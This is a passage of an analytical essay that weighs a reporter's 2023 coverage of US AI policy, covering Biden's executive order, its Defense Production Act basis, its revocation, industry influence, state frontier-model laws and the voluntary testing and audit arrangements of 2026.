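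The order required companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to share safety test results with the government, whatever the tests showed. These were large general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security, public health or safety. The reporters made a larger error here, writing that developers had to share results if the tests showed a possible risk to national security. Until the Commerce Department settled on a technical definition, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

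Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of the general threshold, and probably no model available in October 2023 had crossed it. Like the commitments, this part of the order was aimed at future systems. It used computing power as its measure, which Altman had called the easiest option in May. In *On the Executive Order*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the thresholds were reasonable and conservative but the order's definition of AI was terrible, because it covered ordinary software and might miss systems that mattered.

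Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and how the models had performed in red-teaming. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. These were the order's main direct duties on private companies. Most of the other provisions were instructions to agencies. For example, NIST was to write guidelines for red-teaming, and the Commerce Department was to propose a rule requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models. That rule could bind companies only after the department adopted it.

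The executive order discussed present harms at length. The White House promised not to tolerate AI that disadvantaged people already denied equal opportunity, "from hiring to housing to healthcare". But it planned to keep that promise mainly by issuing guidance and enforcing existing law, while the new reporting duties concerned the most powerful models. That helps explain why, as Williams wrote, experts disagreed about whether the order went far enough on immediate harms.

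### Did the order have legal force?

Ryan-Mosley and Heikkilä wrote that the order lacked specifics on enforcement, and experts in TIME's *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (2023) also had questions about how it would work in practice. This criticism was fair for most of the order. Axios' *Biden signs AI executive order sparking agency work* (2023) reported that only Congress could pass legislation "with teeth", and that some of the methods the administration wanted to standardise, such as red-teaming and detecting AI content, still needed research.

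The reporting duties were stronger than the reporters suggested, because Biden based them on the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let presidents direct industry for national defence. The law also lets the government demand information from companies, and anyone who wilfully refuses can face criminal penalties. The reporters called the use of the Act surprising but did not connect it with their doubts about enforcement.

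Legal specialists took this part more seriously. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) reported that companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Google would have to disclose details of how they train and test their future large models. Dougall and Ostrowski's *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (2024) also described sharing safety tests as mandatory. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Act to compel developers to report. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports that September, but had not adopted it when Biden left office.

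Some accounts overstated the government's power under the order. Good Morning America's *Biden executive order imposes new rules for AI* said the government could force a company to improve or abandon a product after a worrying test. The order's reporting section includes no such power. It required companies to hand over their test results but, unlike Altman's proposal, did not require them to get a licence or permission to release a model.

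Critics also questioned whether Biden could use the Act in this way, and the courts never settled the question. At a hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives, the opening speaker objected that Congress had "wisely" not authorised the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies. The Mercatus Center argued in more detail that the Act's definition of national defence is limited, that earlier presidents had used the law for tangible problems of supply and production, and that parts of the order therefore exceeded Biden's authority. The argument is weakest on the demand for information, which the Act does allow, but it is reasonable to ask whether lawmakers meant that power to cover regular reports on unfinished software.

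Barry Lynn took almost the opposite view in the Open Markets Institute's *Statement on the Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He thought the order showed that the government already had "vast existing authority" over many of the most pressing threats, though he agreed that new law would help.

### Industry's reaction

Ryan-Mosley and Heikkilä judged the White House's approach "friendly to Silicon Valley" because, like Schumer's, it emphasised innovation and competition over restriction. Some in the industry welcomed the order. Linda Moore, president of the trade group TechNet, told Axios that it would strengthen American leadership in AI, and praised its plans for the workforce and for giving more researchers access to computing resources.

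NetChoice, another trade group, attacked the order the day Biden signed it. In *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order*, its vice-president Carl Szabo called the order a "back-door regulatory scheme" and argued that the government should first have worked out how existing rules applied to AI. NetChoice's members included Amazon, Google and Meta, which had all signed the July commitments. They may not have agreed with all of the statement, but three months after making voluntary promises on some of the same subjects, they were paying a group that opposed binding rules. Much of the industry opposed the order even though it was milder than a licensing system.

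### The revocation

The reporters warned that any future president could overturn the order and that it lacked the legitimacy of a law passed by Congress. Anu Bradford, a Columbia University law professor who specialises in digital regulation, told them that Congress was unlikely to produce meaningful AI legislation soon because it was too polarised and dysfunctional. The Senate roadmap of May 2024 supported her prediction.

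The warning about a future president also proved correct. Donald Trump revoked the order in Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. Some accounts give the date as January 23, when he signed another order on AI. But in that order, reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, he told officials to review actions taken under the "revoked" order, so the revocation had already happened. Trump later set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to see frontier models for thirty days before their release, as the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* explained in 2026.

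## Her summary of the year and how it compares with events up to 2026

In January 2024, Ryan-Mosley looked back on 2023 in two pieces and said what she expected next. On January 5, she and her colleagues Heikkilä and Zeyi Yang published a forecast of AI policy around the world, also available as Boston Global Forum's *What's next for AI regulation in 2024?* (2024). The second piece, the "Four lessons" that Government Technology reprinted, was her own review of American policy.

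### The "US flavor of AI policy" and the four lessons

The three reporters thought that a "US flavor of AI policy" had begun to emerge in 2023. It was friendly to the AI industry and relied on best practices, which are recommended methods that companies can usually ignore without penalty. It also left agencies to write rules for their own parts of the economy, so a health regulator might cover medical software and a banking regulator might cover lending software. The European Union, by contrast, had just agreed on a single AI Act, which bans some uses, sets binding standards for "high-risk" ones and backs them with fines. Ryan-Mosley quoted this description of the American approach in her own review as something she had written, so the judgement is hers too.

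Her first lesson was that the United States "isn't planning on putting the screws to Big Tech", though lawmakers planned to engage the industry. She expected agencies to publish best practices in 2024 but let AI companies police themselves.

The second lesson was that the harms of AI would be hard to address. Existential risk had received the biggest headlines, she wrote, while researchers and human rights advocates kept pointing to AI already on the market, such as medical systems that misdiagnose Black and brown patients more often. She expected companies and lawmakers to keep arguing about which uses were high-risk and who should manage the risk.

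Her third lesson was about rivalry between countries. The United States wanted to keep its technological lead over China, and the two were escalating a trade war over the chips used for AI. Ryan-Mosley thought the United States was also competing with Europe to lead on regulation. She noted that Biden had issued his order days before a British summit on AI, and called the timing strategic.

The last lesson was to watch the 2024 elections. She was sure that generative AI would affect them, "likely in a dramatic and unprecedented way".

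### Access and influence

Over the year, Ryan-Mosley described several ways technology companies could shape policy. Altman dined privately with lawmakers, and in June she predicted that regulators would ask chief executives how they wanted to be regulated. In January she wrote that the guest list for the AI Insight Forums had "skewed heavily toward industry", which is true of the first forum but too strong for the whole series. She also thought that Biden's order would rely heavily on companies' cooperation. These examples show that companies had access, but not that access changed what the government did. In her January review, she did not name any provision that a company had added or removed.

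*Governance at a Crossroads*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper by Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues (2025), draws on interviews with industry leaders, members of Congress and congressional staff. A former Senate staffer said that doing nothing suited the companies and that there had been "some capture" of AI policy in the Senate. Another staffer said that bills do not usually pass over the wishes of major industry groups. The lead author, Paulo Carvão, is a former IBM executive, and the team favours partnership between government and industry, so they are unlikely to have been looking for a scandal. But the interviews record what staffers believed, and nobody quoted identifies a clause that a company changed.

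The team also analysed 150 AI bills from the Congress that sat from January 2023 to January 2025. Only 17 got out of committee, and none became law. The former staffer's account would explain this, but so would Congress's low output overall. It enacted 3 percent of all bills, compared with 7 percent in each of the previous two sessions. At 3 percent, four or five of the 150 would have passed, so AI bills did somewhat worse than average, but not by enough to prove much about lobbying. Congress also put some AI provisions into the annual defence act in December 2024, mostly on training, pilot projects and planning rather than regulation. Staffers gave other reasons for the failures, including polarisation, fear of falling behind China, too many competing bills and the lack of a crisis to force members to act.

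Lobbying is easier to see in an earlier case from the same paper, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act of 2021, which would have stopped large platforms from favouring their own products. The bill had strong support in both parties but never reached a vote in the full Senate. Carvão and colleagues blamed heavy lobbying and divisions within both parties over the bill's scope.

The industry was not united, either. Start-up executives told the team that they lacked the resources to take part in policy debates and mostly followed the large firms. Most industry interviewees wanted existing regulators to handle particular uses of AI and opposed a new agency. Their position resembles the policy Ryan-Mosley described and what Montgomery of IBM asked the Senate for in May 2023. But some congressional staff also had doubts about a central regulator, so the resemblance does not prove that the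 companies' requests led to the policy.

R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) describes 2023 very differently. Its author, who had testified at three recent hearings on AI, remembered a debate driven by fear, in which senators were open to new agencies and to licensing before release. The framework that Blumenthal and Hawley published in September 2023 is good support for this account. The law firm Mintz (2023) reported that it would have required licences for AI models "used in high-risk situations". These senators were ready to go much further than Ryan-Mosley's phrase "friendly to the AI industry" suggests.

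Yet the senators who favoured licensing were taking up an idea that Altman, the head of the best-known AI company, had put to them. Their openness to it is good evidence that Congress was willing to be strict, but it does little to show that Congress set its own agenda.

At his second appearance, on May 8, 2025, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous", and that he could hardly imagine complying with 50 different sets of state rules. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman goes to Washington to talk AI*, noted that senators barely challenged him on his change of position. Senators had thus welcomed him warmly both when he asked for a licensing agency and when he argued against one. This fits Ryan-Mosley's view that lawmakers defer to executives, but the second hearing was before a different committee, and Republicans now controlled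 the Senate. The politics had also changed before Altman's position did. Trump had revoked Biden's order in January, and the R Street author thought the changed mood in Washington probably explained part of the shift among technology leaders.

The best evidence that access changed policy comes from June 2026, when Trump signed an order on testing AI models before release. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, some people involved wanted mandatory tests, but David Sacks, the former White House AI czar who still advised it from outside, secured a voluntary scheme and a shorter testing period. Sacks and a White House economic official also pushed for language ruling out compulsory licences, which appears in the final text. The account is specific about who asked for what and got it, but it rests on unnamed sources. Sacks was also the president's adviser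 rather than a company's representative, and Trump had not been keen on the stricter draft anyway.

### New federal laws and the idea of grading risk

The reporters thought Congress might pass new laws, since Schumer had hinted at them, but could not tell which bills would advance. Ryan-Mosley was a little more hopeful in her own review, where she expected Congress to work on privacy, transparency and recommendation algorithms.

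Later events justified her caution. In September 2026, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal, who had led the Altman hearing more than three years earlier, were pressing that month for a vote on their latest AI bill.

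Democrats then won both chambers, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Schumer for majority leader. In a letter released on November 19, the Colorado Democrat John Hickenlooper told both men that the Senate was "acting too slowly" on AI and suggested a select committee on the subject (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Van Hollen answered with a plan that included mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*, 2026). The Associated Press described Senate Democrats as still debating how to set up guardrails (*Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026).

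The reporters also expected agencies to carry out much of Biden's order in 2024, and the new AI Safety Institute to play a leading role. Agencies produced reports and guidance that year, and the institute tested models with OpenAI and Anthropic. But the institute had no regulatory powers, and many people thought it had too little money. Trump's administration later turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which put more emphasis on promoting the technology.

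They were more confident that the United States would grade types and uses of AI by risk, somewhat as the EU does. They cited Chris Meserole, who ran the Frontier Model Forum, which they described as an industry lobbying body. He said sectors and agencies would now have to put NIST's risk framework into practice.

American lawmakers took up the idea of risk in a narrower form. In July 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of their draft Great American AI Act. Obernolte's office called the bill a "national, risk-based framework" in its announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum noted in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) that the draft ranged from workforce training to cybersecurity, but thought the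 rules on frontier models, the most capable ones, mattered most for many companies.

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) explains those rules. Developers would have to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and let licensed outside firms audit them regularly. The forecast was about half right, because the EU also has special duties for powerful models but grades the risk of ordinary uses too, such as AI in schools, health care and policing.

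The Harvard team's count also bears on Ryan-Mosley's second lesson. Of the 150 bills, 71 were mainly about responsible and ethical AI, a category that includes many present harms, and all of them failed. The federal proposals that drew most attention in 2026 dealt with catastrophic risk. The advocates she cited had feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from present harms. But officials in 2026 were responding to a more concrete danger, after Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model in April because it could find and exploit security flaws in software.

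### State laws

Ryan-Mosley wrote that states would be "considering their own regulations", which was correct but greatly understated how much they would do. In the same two years that Congress passed none of the 150 bills, state legislators introduced 636 and enacted more than 100. In the first four months of 2025, lawmakers across the country introduced over 1,000 AI bills, mostly in the states. Republicans in Congress responded by proposing a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which did not become law.

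California, New York and Illinois later passed laws requiring large developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California's law has been in force since January 2026, but the other two had not taken effect by early December. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), described the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

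These duties are binding, so "built on best practices" is a fair description of federal AI policy but not of state policy. The duties are quite light, though. As Bullock pointed out, Elon Musk's company xAI could comply with the California law by publishing a short framework in general terms. In Illinois, companies will pay their own auditors, who may compete to be the least demanding. Bullock thought a federal agency with the power to write detailed rules could do better. But the draft federal act would also have blocked, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, so he opposed it as written.

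### China and the 2024 elections

The forecast of rivalry with China has held up best. By mid-2025 that rivalry was the dominant concern about AI in Congress, according to the R Street Institute. In May 2025 Altman spoke at a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race", whose chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, wanted to "remove restraints" on the supply chain. A year later Trump called off the signing of a stricter version of his testing order and said he was worried about America's lead over China.

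The other half of her lesson, that Washington wanted to compete with Europe as a regulator, proved less accurate. At the 2025 hearing, Cruz and other senators treated European rules as a burden to avoid. The Harvard team also found that American legislators resisted copying foreign models, even though many companies wanted common international standards.

The election forecast is the hardest to judge. Ryan-Mosley called the effect of generative AI the one thing that was sure, then wrote in the next sentence that it was hard to predict what might happen. Some effect was likely, but her claim that it would be dramatic remains unproven. To support it, a researcher would need to show that AI content changed people's beliefs, votes or turnout, not just count fake pictures, and to separate its effect from that of ordinary misinformation, which was common long before ChatGPT.

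She also thought that how people used generative AI in 2024 would be critical in shaping later rules. For federal policy, this prediction has mostly been wrong. The presidential election changed AI policy, but mainly because of who won. The Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump did so on his first day. Congress then turned to China and the state laws, and in 2026 officials worried about cybersecurity. Deceptive election content was not the main issue in any of these disputes.

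### The White House in 2026

Alarm over Mythos led Trump to sign the testing order on June 2, 2026. He asked companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, an NPR report. Companies do not have to take part. The order is more cautious than Trump's earlier policy, but it fits Ryan-Mosley's account of rules that depend on companies' cooperation.

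The arrangement also revived the old complaint about secrecy. In September, advocacy organisations wrote to Trump asking his administration to publish its confidential framework for the tests (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

Ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock called this a "de facto licensing regime" and thought its legal basis might be questionable. The action does not fit Ryan-Mosley's reading, because a government that was simply friendly to industry would not have done this to a leading American company. But it was an improvised response to one model, and Bullock complained that officials had no proper law to use instead.

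Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on September 29 covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), in *What's In A Name?*, explained that Trump had told agencies to use the term without changing the legal definition of AI. Of the six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also made the voluntary commitments of July 2023. Nvidia was among the eight companies that joined in September 2023, and SpaceX had not joined. Amazon and Microsoft made the July 2023 commitments but did not sign the accord.

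The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met Trump's AI task force. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by then.

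This is more definite than the 2023 commitments, under which the companies had not agreed on who would provide outside oversight. But the companies will hire the auditors themselves, so the questions about independence and access raised in Raji's account of the first forum remain open. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord legally binding. As it stands, the accord closely matches the policy Ryan-Mosley described in January 2024, because it relies on promises that the companies helped shape and can break without a legal penalty.
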